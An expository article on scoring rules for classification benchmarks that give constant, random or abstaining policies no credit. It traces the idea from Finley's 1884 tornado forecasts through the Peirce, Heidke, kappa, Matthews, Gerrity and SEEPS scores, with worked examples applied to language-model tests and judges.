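# Benchmark scoring rules that give trivial or constant policies no credit

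## How a system that ignores the question can score well

A benchmark is a set of test items together with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a system's outputs into a number. Weather services use benchmarks to judge forecasts, doctors to judge diagnostic tests, and developers of language models to compare models. In all three fields, many ordinary scoring rules can give a high score to a system that ignores its input. For example, a diagnostic test that returns "healthy" for every patient is right nearly all the time if nearly all the patients are healthy. The study of scoring rules that give such systems no credit goes back to a dispute over tornado forecasts in 1884, and meteorologists have since worked out much of the theory.

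### Finley's tornado forecasts

John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experimental forecasting programme from March to May 1884. Twice a day he studied the latest weather maps and stated, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, whether conditions favoured tornadoes over the next eight hours (sixteen for some of the May forecasts). Finley published his results by month. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled them into a single table of the kind that statisticians now use for any yes/no forecast:

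| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct "no" calls) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured his forecasts by accuracy, the percentage that came true. He was right 28 times when he forecast a tornado and 2,680 times when he forecast none, which is 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts. A forecaster who never forecast a tornado would have been wrong 51 times and right 2,752 times, which is 98.2%.

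Finley's forecasts were in effect the constant forecast of "no tornado" with 100 calls changed to "tornado". Each change that turned out to be a hit gained him one correct forecast, and each false alarm lost him one. He had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so he finished 44 correct forecasts behind the constant "no". A tornado warning raises expected accuracy only if it is more likely than not to come true, which is a high standard for tornado warnings. Finley met it once, in the eight-hour forecasts for May, when eight of his ten tornado warnings were correct and his accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for the constant "no".

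Finley could also have raised his overall accuracy by discarding some of his tornado warnings at random. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculated the effect of discarding 49% of them. This would remove 14 of the 28 hits, but also 35 of the 72 false alarms. Accuracy would rise to 97.4%, even though the forecasts would contain less information about tornadoes.

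### The replies of 1884

A month after Finley's article, someone signing as "G" wrote in *Science* that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could do about as well by predicting no tornadoes all season. G argued that an expert's value is how much better they do than such a person. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that "G" was the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert, though nobody has shown it.

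Gilbert certainly made the same point under his own name in September. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints the opening of Gilbert's article, in which he wrote that the fallacy was treating forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of a common one as equally difficult. He added that always forecasting "no tornado" beat Finley in every period Finley had published. On the published counts, this is true of each month but not of the eight-hour May forecasts alone.

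Gilbert then offered two replacements, both of which Murphy recomputes. One, the ratio of verification, leaves out the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. It divides the hits by the number of occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 28/123, or 0.228. Gilbert saw that this ratio was inadequate because it depends heavily on how common the event is. If we treat "no tornado" as the event, the same formula gives Finley 0.966 and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado 0.982, so the constant forecast again scores higher.

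His other measure, the ratio of success, subtracts the hits expected by chance. Someone who issues 100 tornado warnings at random, when tornadoes occur on 51 of 2,803 occasions, should expect 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted this number from the numerator and denominator of his first ratio and got (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216. The result is the same whichever outcome counts as the event. A forecaster who never warns or always warns scores exactly zero.

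The logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce replied in November with a different measure. He imagined that two witnesses had produced the forecasts between them, one infallible and the other completely ignorant, and calculated what share of the questions the infallible witness must have answered to yield a table like Finley's. The result was 0.523. This share, too, is zero for anyone who always gives the same forecast.

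The mathematician M. H. Doolittle did not think that subtracting luck solved the problem. He had proposed his own measure early in 1885, but three years later he argued that the real mistake was to average success rates over two quite different kinds of prediction. He corrected Finley's accuracy for chance and obtained 0.355, but rejected the result, remarking that the correction only made the worthlessness of such mixed percentages "less apparent". He had a point, since no single figure can summarize a table of four counts without losing information. But people who compare many systems usually want one figure to rank them by, and a ranking is hard to trust if a forecaster with no knowledge can place near the top.

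### Policies, rates and expected scores

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to turn an input into an output. Finley's policy was a way of reading weather maps that was never fully written down. Predicting "no tornado" whatever the map shows is also a policy, but a *trivial* one, because the content of the input doesn't affect the output.

Three fractions from the table are enough to compare the two. The *base rate* is the share of items that belong to the category in question. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, or 1.8%. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of true cases that the policy flags. Finley flagged 28 of 51 tornadoes, so H = 0.549. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of non-cases that the policy flags. Finley flagged 72 of 2,752 occasions without tornadoes, so F = 0.026. Peirce's score of 0.523 is H − F.

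H and F are both 0 for a policy that never warns and both 1 for one that always warns. A policy that warns at random also has equal rates in the long run, because it is as likely to warn on a tornado day as on a quiet day. Stephenson calculated the table that random warnings would produce if there were as many of them as Finley issued. Before rounding, it has 1.8 hits and 98.2 false alarms, and both rates are 3.6%. Finley's low false-alarm rate proves little by itself, because anyone who seldom warns will have a low one. The evidence of his skill is that his hit rate was about twenty times his false-alarm rate.

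The *expected score* of a policy is the average number of points per item that it would earn over a very long run of items. To calculate it one needs to know how often each category is the correct one, and that set of frequencies is the *reference distribution*. (Forecasters call it the climatology.) With one point for a correct forecast and none for a wrong one, and with tornadoes on 1.8% of occasions, the expected scores are:

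- 0.982 for "never a tornado";
- 0.018 for "always a tornado";
- 0.947 for random warnings at Finley's rate, since 0.036 × 0.018 + 0.964 × 0.982 = 0.947.

The figure for random warnings is an average of the figures for the two constant forecasts, weighted by how often the random forecaster uses each output. This holds for any score that awards points based on the output and the correct category. A random policy therefore cannot have a higher expected score than the best constant policy, so a benchmark designer who has checked every constant output does not need to check random policies.

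### Three ways of ignoring the input

A *constant policy* gives the same output to every input. If the correct answer to 70% of the questions in a yes/no test is "yes", a language model that always answers "yes" scores 70%. The model's developers might mistake that score for a mediocre grasp of the subject, even though getting it requires no knowledge of the subject.

A *random policy* chooses its output by chance, without reading the input. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that picks letters at random gets about a quarter of the questions right. Most readers of test results know this and subtract the 25%. They are less likely to subtract the right amount when some categories are more common than others, as in Finley's example, where the random forecaster scores 94.7%.

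The remaining trivial policy is to do nothing. Suppose a tester asks a language-model agent (a model that can operate software) to tidy a folder, then checks only that no important file has disappeared. An agent that stops immediately passes. This is technically a constant policy whose output is always empty, but it is worth naming separately because designers tend to list the answers they hope for and forget that their scoring rule also assigns a score to an empty output. Replying "I don't know" to every question, the extreme case of abstention, raises a similar problem.

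### Equal scores and no credit

There are two things one might ask of a scoring rule to deal with these policies, and people easily run them together.

One requirement is that all constant policies should score the same. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, call a score *equitable* with respect to a reference distribution if every constant forecast has the same expected score under that distribution. They trace the word to a 1992 paper by Gandin and Murphy, and the idea to Peirce's measure. Random policies also get this expected score, because their expected scores are averages of the constant ones. The definition does not require the shared score to be zero.

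The other demand, called the *no-credit requirement*, is that no trivial policy should have an expected score above zero. Trivial policies can still have different expected scores at or below zero.

A small invented benchmark shows how a system can score well while ignoring the question. It contains 100 claims, 80 true and 20 false, and a language model must label each claim "true" or "false" or leave it blank. The entries are expected points per claim.

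| Scoring rule | Perfect labels | Always "true" | Always "false" | Fair coin | Always blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: 1 if right, 0 otherwise | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flat penalty: +1 if right, −4 if wrong, 0 if blank | 1.00 | 0 | −3.00 | −1.50 | 0 |
| Weighted: "true" earns +1 if right and −4 if wrong; "false" earns +4 if right and −1 if wrong; 0 if blank | 1.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
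| Weighted, plus 1 point on every claim | 2.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy fails both requirements. The flat penalty meets the no-credit requirement, since no trivial policy scores above zero, but it is not equitable, because "always true" scores three points higher than "always false" although neither policy involves reading the claims. Adding a point per claim to the weighted rule keeps it equitable, because every trivial policy's score rises by the same amount, but they all now get credit. The weighted rule without the bonus meets both requirements, as does any equitable score that gives every trivial policy zero. In that sense, the no-credit requirement is the weaker of the two.

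The gap also matters for systems with some ability. A model that labels 75% of the true claims and 75% of the false ones correctly averages 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25 points under the flat penalty, which is less than it would get by leaving every answer blank or calling every claim true. Under the weighted rule it averages 0.80, half of the perfect score. Someone who loses four times as much from a wrong label as they gain from a right one may prefer the flat penalty, and would be right not to use this model. But the negative score would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model can tell true claims from false ones.

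This problem matters more when developers use a score to choose among systems or to train one, because a system can then raise its score by moving towards a trivial policy without getting any better at the task. On the yes/no test with 70% "yes" answers, a weak model whose "no" replies are wrong more than half the time will gain, on average, from switching some of them to "yes" at random. According to Murphy, the effect of a measure on the forecaster's choices seems not to have been raised in the 1880s, but it had appeared in print by 1950. Taggart and Loveday write that when developers select or tune forecasting systems by score, a better score can come from better information, but also from a drift towards whatever behaviour the score rewards. Kluepfel's 2004 slides, *Equitable Skill Score Use in the U.S. National Weather Service*, list among the virtues of equitable scores that a clever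 forecaster cannot game them. This holds for constant and random forecasts but is too strong as a general claim, since a forecaster with information may still score best by shading the forecast to suit the reference distribution.

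## Equitable scores for two categories

### Gandin and Murphy's two conditions

In 1992 Gandin and Murphy set two conditions for an equitable score. The equal-score condition requires every constant policy and every random policy to have the same expected score. The fixed-points condition requires the score to be an average over the items, with set points for a hit, a false alarm, a miss and a correct "no". These points may depend on the base rate, which forecasters can't change, but not on the forecaster's own results.

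Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, justify the equal-score condition by arguing that constant and random forecasts are all equally unskilled, so it would be odd if some scored better than others. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010), in *Equitability Revisited*, describe what can go wrong without this condition. Suppose that, under some measure, random forecasts with 90% "yes" answers score better than random forecasts with 10%. A meteorologist with a little skill who says "yes" 10% of the time may then rank below someone who says "yes" at random 90% of the time, and could get a better score by guessing the same way.

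The fixed-points condition is harder to defend, and Hogan and colleagues would drop it. They suspect that Gandin and Murphy included it only to narrow the class of measures enough to do the algebra. One advantage of the condition is that correcting an error adds as much to a poor forecaster's score as to a nearly perfect one's. In earlier work, Hogan and others had estimated how quickly weather forecasts lose skill at longer ranges, and a measure without this property made the skill seem to last misleadingly long. Fixed points also let a benchmark's designer publish the points for each answer before anyone takes the test.

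In symbols, the definition that Taggart and Loveday use requires that, for some constant c,

E[S(x, Y)] = c for every possible output x,

where S(x, y) is the number of points that output x earns when the correct answer is y, and Y is a correct answer drawn from the reference distribution. Because S depends only on the output and the correct answer, this definition has the fixed-points condition built in.

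Some meteorologists have used "equitable" differently. Hogan and colleagues cite Marzban, who in 1998 reserved it for measures that give their best score when a forecaster predicts an event exactly as often as it occurs. He found every measure he examined inequitable by that standard, including the Peirce score, which meets both of Gandin and Murphy's conditions.

### Deriving the Peirce score

With two categories, the conditions leave almost no choice. Let p be the base rate of "yes", and let a, b, c and d now stand for the points earned by a hit, a false alarm, a miss and a correct "no". A policy with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F has an expected score of

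pH·a + (1 − p)F·b + p(1 − H)·c + (1 − p)(1 − F)·d.

Now set both constant policies to 0 and a perfect system to 1:

- Always "yes" has H = F = 1, so pa + (1 − p)b = 0.
- Always "no" has H = F = 0, so pc + (1 − p)d = 0.
- A perfect system has H = 1 and F = 0, so pa + (1 − p)d = 1.

The equation for always "yes" means that (1 − p)b can be replaced by −pa in the expected score, and the equation for always "no" means that pc can be replaced by −(1 − p)d. The expected score becomes

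pa(H − F) + (1 − p)d(H − F) = [pa + (1 − p)d](H − F) = H − F,

because the term in square brackets is 1 by the equation for a perfect system. This is the Peirce score.

There are three equations and four unknowns, so many different sets of points satisfy them, but they all give the same total. For example, a designer could award 1/p for a hit, −1/(1 − p) for a false alarm and nothing for any "no" answer. A designer who wants both kinds of error to cost the same must set b = c, and then the three equations have only one solution:

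| | Correct answer is "yes" | Correct answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Output "yes" | (1 − p)/p | −1 |
| Output "no" | −1 | p/(1 − p) |

This is the usual scoring matrix for the Peirce score. A correct answer earns more when it belongs to the rarer category. Compared with the matrix that gives nothing for a "no" answer, this one gives 1 point less on every item whose correct answer is "yes" and p/(1 − p) points more on every other item, whatever the system's output. These differences cancel over the whole test as long as p is the test's own base rate and not an estimate from elsewhere.

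The weighted rule for the invented benchmark of true and false claims used these points on a different scale, since its average is the Peirce score multiplied by 1.6. The model that labelled 75% of each kind correctly had a Peirce score of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so it averaged 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 points.

Hogan and colleagues show that any measure that meets both of Gandin and Murphy's conditions equals the Peirce score times a positive number, which may depend on the base rate, plus a constant. If the constant is positive, trivial policies get credit. For instance, a score that Gringorten proposed in 1967 is the Peirce score plus 1, so a forecaster who always says "no" earns 1.

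A system with a positive Peirce score can't raise it by changing answers at random. Stephenson points out that discarding a fraction k of the "yes" answers multiplies H and F by 1 − k, and therefore the score as well. Changing a fraction k of the "no" answers to "yes" has the same effect on the score. When Stephenson discarded 49% of Finley's tornado warnings, accuracy rose, but the Peirce score fell from 0.523 to 0.261 (with the counts rounded to whole forecasts).

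### Three scores for Finley

In Finley's table, p is 51/2,803, or 0.018, so a hit is worth 53.96 points and a correct "no" 0.0185 points. His 28 hits earn 1,510.9 points, his 2,680 correct "no" calls earn 49.7, and his 95 errors lose him 95. The total is 1,465.6, or 0.523 per forecast, the same as H − F. The correct "no" calls, which made up nearly all of Finley's accuracy, earn only about 3% of the points he gains.

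The Heidke score takes the forecasts' accuracy, subtracts the accuracy of random forecasts with the same number of warnings, and divides by the largest possible improvement over those random forecasts. For Finley's forecasts, this is (0.9661 − 0.9474)/(1 − 0.9474) = 0.355, which Doolittle worked out and rejected. Gilbert's ratio of success, which meteorologists now call the equitable threat score, gives 0.216.

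The three figures are on different scales but rest on the same evidence. With the totals fixed at 51 tornadoes and 100 warnings, an extra hit raises all three, so the probability of doing at least as well as Finley by luck is the same whichever one we use. Hogan and colleagues put that probability at 6 × 10⁻²⁹.

### What constant policies earn under common measures

Most people who evaluate classifiers (systems that sort items into categories) do not use any of these scores. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, cite a meta-analysis in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates, which are just accuracy subtracted from 1. Four other measures are common in machine learning:

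- F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with the hit rate. It equals twice the number of hits, divided by twice the number of hits plus the false alarms and misses.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "yes" items and the accuracy on "no" items, or (1 + H − F)/2.
- Cohen's kappa is the Heidke score under another name.
- The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the system's answers and the correct ones, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

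The table compares the scores on the invented benchmark, where "true" counts as "yes" and p = 0.8. The "75% model" column is for the system that labels three-quarters of each kind of claim correctly.

| Measure | Always "yes" | Always "no" | 75% model | Equal scores? | Fixed points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p = 0.80 | 1 − p = 0.20 | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| F1 | 2p/(1 + p) = 0.89 | 0 | 0.83 | No | No |
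| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | Yes | No |
| Matthews correlation | Undefined, usually set to 0 | Undefined, usually set to 0 | 0.42 | Yes, if set to 0 | No |
| Peirce score | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |

Accuracy and F1 can both rank a system that always says "yes" above one that can tell true claims from false ones. People often recommend F1 for unbalanced data, and it does give a score of zero to a system that never says "yes", but a system that always says "yes" scores very well when that is the common answer. F1 is closely related to the ratio of verification, Gilbert's first attempt at replacing Finley's accuracy. If Gilbert's ratio is J, then F1 is 2J/(1 + J), so the two always rank systems in the same order.

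Balanced accuracy meets both of Gandin and Murphy's conditions but not the no-credit requirement, because every trivial policy has an expected score of 0.5. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 gives the Peirce score, for which every trivial policy has an expected score of 0. This rescaling doesn't change any ranking, but it makes a worthless system easier to spot.

Kappa meets the equal-score condition without having fixed points. Hogan and colleagues write it as the Peirce score multiplied by

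2p(1 − p)/(p + q − 2pq),

where q is the share of "yes" answers that the system gives. Among random policies that say "yes" a given number of times, this factor is the same for all and the Peirce score averages zero, so kappa averages zero too. The factor equals 1 when p is one half or when the system says "yes" exactly as often as "yes" is correct. Otherwise kappa and the Peirce score differ.

Finley's forecasts show how the points can depend on the forecaster's own results. His kappa equals the average score he would get if each correct forecast earned 1 point and each error lost 18. If he had issued 51 warnings instead of 100, each error would have lost 27. He therefore could not have known the penalty for an error until he had finished forecasting. The Matthews correlation depends on the forecaster's results in a similar way, since it equals the Peirce score multiplied by the square root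 of p(1 − p)/[q(1 − q)].

In the machine-learning paper *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022) say a measure has a constant baseline if random labellings get the same expected score however many items they assign to each category. Balanced accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation have this property, but accuracy and F1 do not. The definition excludes policies that give every item the same label, so the Matthews correlation can qualify even though it is undefined for them. Benchmark designers can't exclude these policies, so anyone using the Matthews correlation should state in advance what score a constant policy gets.

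Gösgens and colleagues prove that no two-category measure can have a constant baseline, convert linearly into a distance and also rise whenever a system corrects an error. Accuracy lacks only the constant baseline. It converts into a distance because the share of items on which two sets of labels differ behaves like one. This is useful when the benchmark's answer key contains errors, because if a model's labels are close to the key, and the key is close to the truth, then the model's labels can't be far from the truth.

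### Why the "equitable threat score" is not equitable

Hogan and colleagues trace the modern name of Gilbert's ratio of success to Mesinger and Black, who used it in 1992 and had noticed that constant forecasts of either outcome get the same score. Both do get zero, but Gandin and Murphy also required random forecasts to get that score on average.

A test with four items is enough to show that they don't. Suppose that two of the correct answers are "yes" and two are "no", and that a policy picks two items at random and answers "yes" to those. It should expect one hit by chance. Gilbert's formula subtracts this one hit from both the actual hits and the number of items that are "yes" in either the key or the policy's answers, then divides. There are three possible outcomes:

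- With probability 1/6, the policy gets two hits and scores (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1.
- With probability 4/6, it gets one hit and scores (1 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.
- With probability 1/6, it gets no hits and scores (0 − 1)/(4 − 1) = −1/3.

The random forecast's expected equitable threat score is 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9. The Peirce scores for the same outcomes are 1, 0 and −1, which average zero. Good luck raises the equitable threat score by more than equally bad luck lowers it, because the denominator shrinks as hits increase. The changing denominator also violates the fixed-points condition, so the equitable threat score fails both conditions.

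A random forecaster's average score can differ from zero even when the measure gives zero for the average table that forecaster would produce. People often check only the score of the average table, which hides the problem. The two scores are equal only if the measure awards fixed points for each outcome or, like kappa, behaves as if it did once the number of "yes" answers is known.

In a long test, a random policy's results bunch closely around the average table, so the discrepancy shrinks. Hogan and colleagues call a measure *asymptotically equitable* if it meets the equal-score condition only in the limit of an infinitely large sample. For the "equitable threat score", a random policy's expected score falls below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 items, and it is 0.0001 with as many forecasts as Finley made. Because the score is not strictly equitable, Hogan and colleagues recommend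 calling it the Gilbert skill score, but the error is too small to matter in a test of ordinary length. F1 has a more serious problem, because it would not become equitable with any amount of data.

The gap is also much larger for some measures that meteorologists use for rare events. They adopted these measures because the Peirce and Heidke scores approach zero as an event becomes rarer, which makes it hard to see whether forecasters have any skill. The odds ratio skill score multiplies the hits by the correct "no" calls and the misses by the false alarms, then divides the difference between the two products by their sum. The symmetric extreme dependency score uses logarithms of the hits and of the hits expected by chance.

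The odds ratio skill score and the symmetric extreme dependency score are both asymptotically equitable, but they need large samples to bring a random policy's expected score close to zero. If events and "yes" forecasts each make up 10% of the total, the expected score comes within about 0.01 of zero only at around 1,000 forecasts. If they each make up 2%, it takes about 25,000. Both sample sizes give a random policy ten expected hits, the number Hogan and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb. Random warnings at Finley's rate would give only 1.8 expected hits, with expected scores of −0.14 on the odds ratio skill score and −0.15 on the symmetric extreme dependency score. With a base rate of 2% and fewer than about 1,000 forecasts, both expected scores are below −0.5. A forecaster with slight skill could then average less than zero, and so do worse on the symmetric extreme dependency score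 than a policy of always warning, which scores zero.

Hogan and colleagues propose calculating the expected score of a random policy for a given base rate and number of "yes" answers, subtracting it from the system's score, and dividing by the gap between the random score and a perfect one. The adjusted score meets the equal-score condition at any sample size and keeps the original measure's sensitivity to skill at rare events. Finley's "equitable threat score" stays at 0.216 after the adjustment, and his symmetric extreme dependency score rises from 0.593 to 0.646. There is often no formula for the random score, so a computer has to work through all the possible tables.

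### Kappa or Matthews correlation instead of the Peirce score?

Kappa and the Matthews correlation also give random policies zero on average, so the equal-score condition alone is no reason to prefer the Peirce score. One reasonable objection to the Peirce score concerns rare events. Stephenson notes that when "no" is the correct answer to nearly every item, false alarms hardly affect the score. If Finley had issued twice as many false alarms, with nothing else changed, his Peirce score would have fallen only from 0.523 to 0.497. His kappa would have fallen from 0.355 to 0.229, and his Matthews correlation from 0.377 to 0.277.

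Hand and colleagues give an example in which this could be expensive. A system for detecting credit-card fraud correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones, but only one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent. About 91% of the transactions it flags are therefore legitimate, and the bank will spend most of its investigation budget on honest customers. The system's Peirce score is 0.98. The bank could judge the system better from its Matthews correlation, which is 0.30, or its kappa, which is 0.16.

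But suppose someone tests the same system on a sample that is half fraudulent and half legitimate. If it still classifies 99% of each kind correctly, all three measures equal 0.98. The Peirce score is unchanged, but kappa has risen from 0.16 to 0.98 because the tester picked a different mix of transactions. This is a problem for benchmarks because the designer often chooses the mix for convenience, and it may not resemble the one users will meet. A bank that knows its own fraud rate can use H and F, but not kappa alone, to calculate how many false alarms to expect.

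Gösgens and colleagues also object that balanced accuracy (and so the Peirce score) is not symmetric. Swapping the forecasts with the observations lowers Finley's Peirce score from 0.523 to 0.272 but leaves kappa and the Matthews correlation unchanged. They recommend the Matthews correlation for two categories, since it has every property on their list except convertibility into a distance. Kappa does less well. For instance, if a system has one correct "no", one miss and three false alarms, removing one of the false alarms lowers its kappa from −0.43 to −0.50. This can happen only to systems that already do worse than chance, so it will seldom affect a choice between serious candidates.

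Stephenson sees no inherent merit in this kind of symmetry, and he seems to be right for benchmarks. A model's answers and the answer key play different roles, so the score doesn't need to stay the same when the two are swapped. Symmetry makes more sense when comparing two human annotators, because neither one's labels are the standard for judging the other's.

Gösgens and colleagues tested how often measures disagree about which of two forecasts is better, using a model from Yandex's weather service that estimates the probability of rain. They turned its estimates into six versions of a yes/no forecast, each with a different cut-off, and compared the versions in pairs. Accuracy and balanced accuracy disagreed 96.5% of the time, balanced accuracy and kappa 58.9%, and kappa and the Matthews correlation only 6.7%. Kappa and F1 disagreed 3.3% of the time, even though F1 isn't equitable. All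 six versions used the same probability estimates and differed only in how readily they forecast rain, so these results provide little evidence of how often the measures would disagree about systems whose estimates differ in quality.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using the Peirce score, which they call Youden's J, to choose a judge, meaning a language model or human annotator that labels the outputs of other models. Suppose a judge flags a share H of harmful replies and a share F of harmless ones. If a share r of a model's replies are harmful, the judge will flag a share F + r(H − F) of all its replies. For two models that produce harmful replies at rates r₁ and r₂, the judge's figures will differ by (r₁ − r₂)(H − F). The Peirce score, H − F, is therefore the fraction of the true difference that shows up in the judge's figures. A judge with a score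 of 0.5 will report a ten-point difference between two models as five points. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models, which might not hold if one of them writes in a style that the judge finds harder to read. The judge's kappa gives this fraction only if it happens to equal the Peirce score on the sample used to test the judge.

For a benchmark that tests whether a system can tell two kinds of item apart, the Peirce score is usually the better choice, because the mix of items doesn't affect it and the designer can fix the points in advance. But it can't fully describe a table of results on its own, because that takes two numbers even when the number of items in each category is known. Hogan and colleagues advise reporting a measure of bias alongside any measure of skill. The simplest is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of items for which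 "yes" is correct. For Finley it was 1.96, so he warned of tornadoes nearly twice as often as they occurred.

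## Three or more categories, and how outputs are sorted into them

Many benchmarks sort outputs into more than two categories. Suppose a language model is given a test of 100 questions. The test's designers have decided that 60 questions deserve a full answer, 30 deserve a partial answer (general information without the dangerous details), and 10 deserve a refusal. The test scores only the kind of reply, not its factual accuracy. The categories are ordered by helpfulness, so refusing a question that deserves a full answer is a worse error than answering it in part.

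This test has three categories, so its scoring matrix has nine entries. Equitability leaves the designers quite a lot of freedom in choosing them, whereas with two categories it left them almost none.

### What equitability leaves open

Researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts met this problem when designing a score for rain forecasts. In *A New Equitable Score Suitable for Verifying Precipitation in NWP* (numerical weather prediction), Rodwell, Richardson and Hewson (2010) count the equations that constrain the scoring matrix. With n categories, the matrix has n² entries. Each of the n constant policies must have an expected score of 0 and a perfect system must have an expected score of 1, which gives n + 1 equations. Random policies add no more. Three categories therefore give only four equations, too few to determine the nine entries.

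Gandin and Murphy narrowed the choice by requiring the matrix to be symmetric, so that output A gets the same score when B is correct as output B does when A is correct. With two categories, this gives the usual matrix for the Peirce score. With three, symmetry adds three equations but still leaves two entries free.

Meteorologists have filled that gap in different ways. Two published symmetric scores are Gerrity's, from 1992, and LEPS ("linear error in probability space"), from 1996. Here are the points each gives when three ordered categories are equally common.

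| Output compared with correct category | Gerrity | LEPS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the lowest or highest category | 5/4 | 4/3 |
| Correct, in the middle category | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| One step off | −1/4 | −1/6 |
| Two steps off | −1 | −7/6 |

Gerrity's matrix and LEPS are both equitable, but they can rank two systems differently. Suppose one system correctly classifies every item from the outer categories but puts every middle item in the lowest category. It scores 0.75 under Gerrity's matrix and 0.83 under LEPS. Another system recognizes the correct category 80% of the time and picks one at random otherwise. It scores 0.80 under both, so it ranks above the first system under Gerrity's matrix but below it under LEPS.

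### Gerrity's two-way splits

Gerrity's method turns one question with several answers into several yes/no questions. A scale of n ordered categories has n − 1 boundaries, and each boundary splits the scale in two. Gerrity calculated a Peirce score for each split and took the average. This average determines every entry in the matrix.

The invented test has two boundaries. The full-answer boundary separates full answers from everything else, and 60% of the questions fall on the "full" side. The refusal boundary separates refusals from answers of any kind, and 90% of the questions fall on the "answer" side. Suppose a model gives a full answer where a partial one was correct. It is wrong about the full-answer boundary, which earns −1. It is right about the refusal boundary, since both replies are answers of some kind, and being right on the common side earns 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. The average is −0.44.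 The same procedure gives the other eight entries:

| | Full answer is correct | Partial answer is correct | Refusal is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers in full | 0.39 | −0.44 | −1.00 |
| Model answers in part | −0.44 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Model refuses | −1.00 | 0.25 | 5.25 |

An average of equitable scores is also equitable, so each constant policy has an expected score of 0. For "always refuse", this is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.25 = 0. Some near misses earn a little credit, such as 0.25 for a partial answer to a question that deserved a refusal. This fits Kluepfel's description of these scores as giving a modest reward for "near hits" on rare events.

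Although the matrix is symmetric, it penalizes one direction of error more than the other. Giving a full answer when a partial one is correct earns −0.44, as does giving a partial answer when a full one is correct. But a correct partial answer earns 0.81 and a correct full answer earns 0.39, so the model loses 1.25 points by answering too fully and only 0.83 by holding back. Taggart and Loveday make this point about symmetric matrices in general. Subtracting what the correct output would have earned usually removes the symmetry, so a symmetric matrix can't guarantee that a score treats errors in the two directions alike.

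### The general penalty matrix

Taggart and Loveday put Gerrity's score into a larger family, written as penalties, so that lower is better and a correct output costs nothing. Number the categories 1 to N in order. Let Pₖ be the share of items whose correct category is k or lower, and let wₖ be a weight, zero or more, that the designer gives to the boundary between categories k and k + 1. The penalty for output i when the correct category is j is

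- 0 if i = j;
- the sum of wₖPₖ over the boundaries from k = i to j − 1, if i is lower than j;
- the sum of wₖ(1 − Pₖ) over the boundaries from k = j to i − 1, if i is higher than j.

An output incurs a penalty for each boundary between it and the correct category, and the penalty depends on the direction of the error.

Any choice of weights gives an equitable score. At any boundary k, a constant output below the boundary is on the wrong side for a share 1 − Pₖ of the items and incurs a penalty of wₖPₖ on each. A constant output above it is on the wrong side for a share Pₖ and incurs a penalty of wₖ(1 − Pₖ) on each. The expected penalty is wₖPₖ(1 − Pₖ) in both cases, so the sum over all boundaries is the same for every constant policy.

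Rodwell and colleagues' own score, SEEPS ("stable equitable error in probability space"), is the three-category member of this family with wₖ = 1/[2Pₖ(1 − Pₖ)]. With these weights, each toll is 1 divided by twice the share of items on the correct side of the boundary. For the invented test, P₁ = 0.6 and P₂ = 0.9, so the tolls are:

- 1/(2 × 0.4) = 1.25 for a full answer when something less was correct;
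- 1/(2 × 0.6) = 0.83 for anything less than a full answer when a full answer was correct;
- 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5 for an answer of any kind when a refusal was correct;
- 1/(2 × 0.9) = 0.56 for a refusal when an answer of some kind was correct.

An error of two steps pays two tolls, so the complete matrix is:

| | Full answer is correct | Partial answer is correct | Refusal is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
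| Model answers in full | 0 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Model answers in part | 0.83 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Model refuses | 1.39 | 0.56 | 0 |

The expected penalties of the three constant policies, before rounding, are:

- "always answer in full": 0.3 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 6.25 = 0.375 + 0.625 = 1;
- "always answer in part": 0.6 × 0.833 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1;
- "always refuse": 0.6 × 1.389 + 0.3 × 0.556 = 0.833 + 0.167 = 1.

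If the benchmark reports 1 minus the penalty, every constant policy gets 0 and a perfect system gets 1.

### Why SEEPS and Gerrity's score are equivalent

Taggart and Loveday call two scores equivalent if rescaling one and adding an amount that depends only on the correct category gives the other. A system can't affect that amount, so the same outputs are best under both scores, and if one score is equitable, so is the other.

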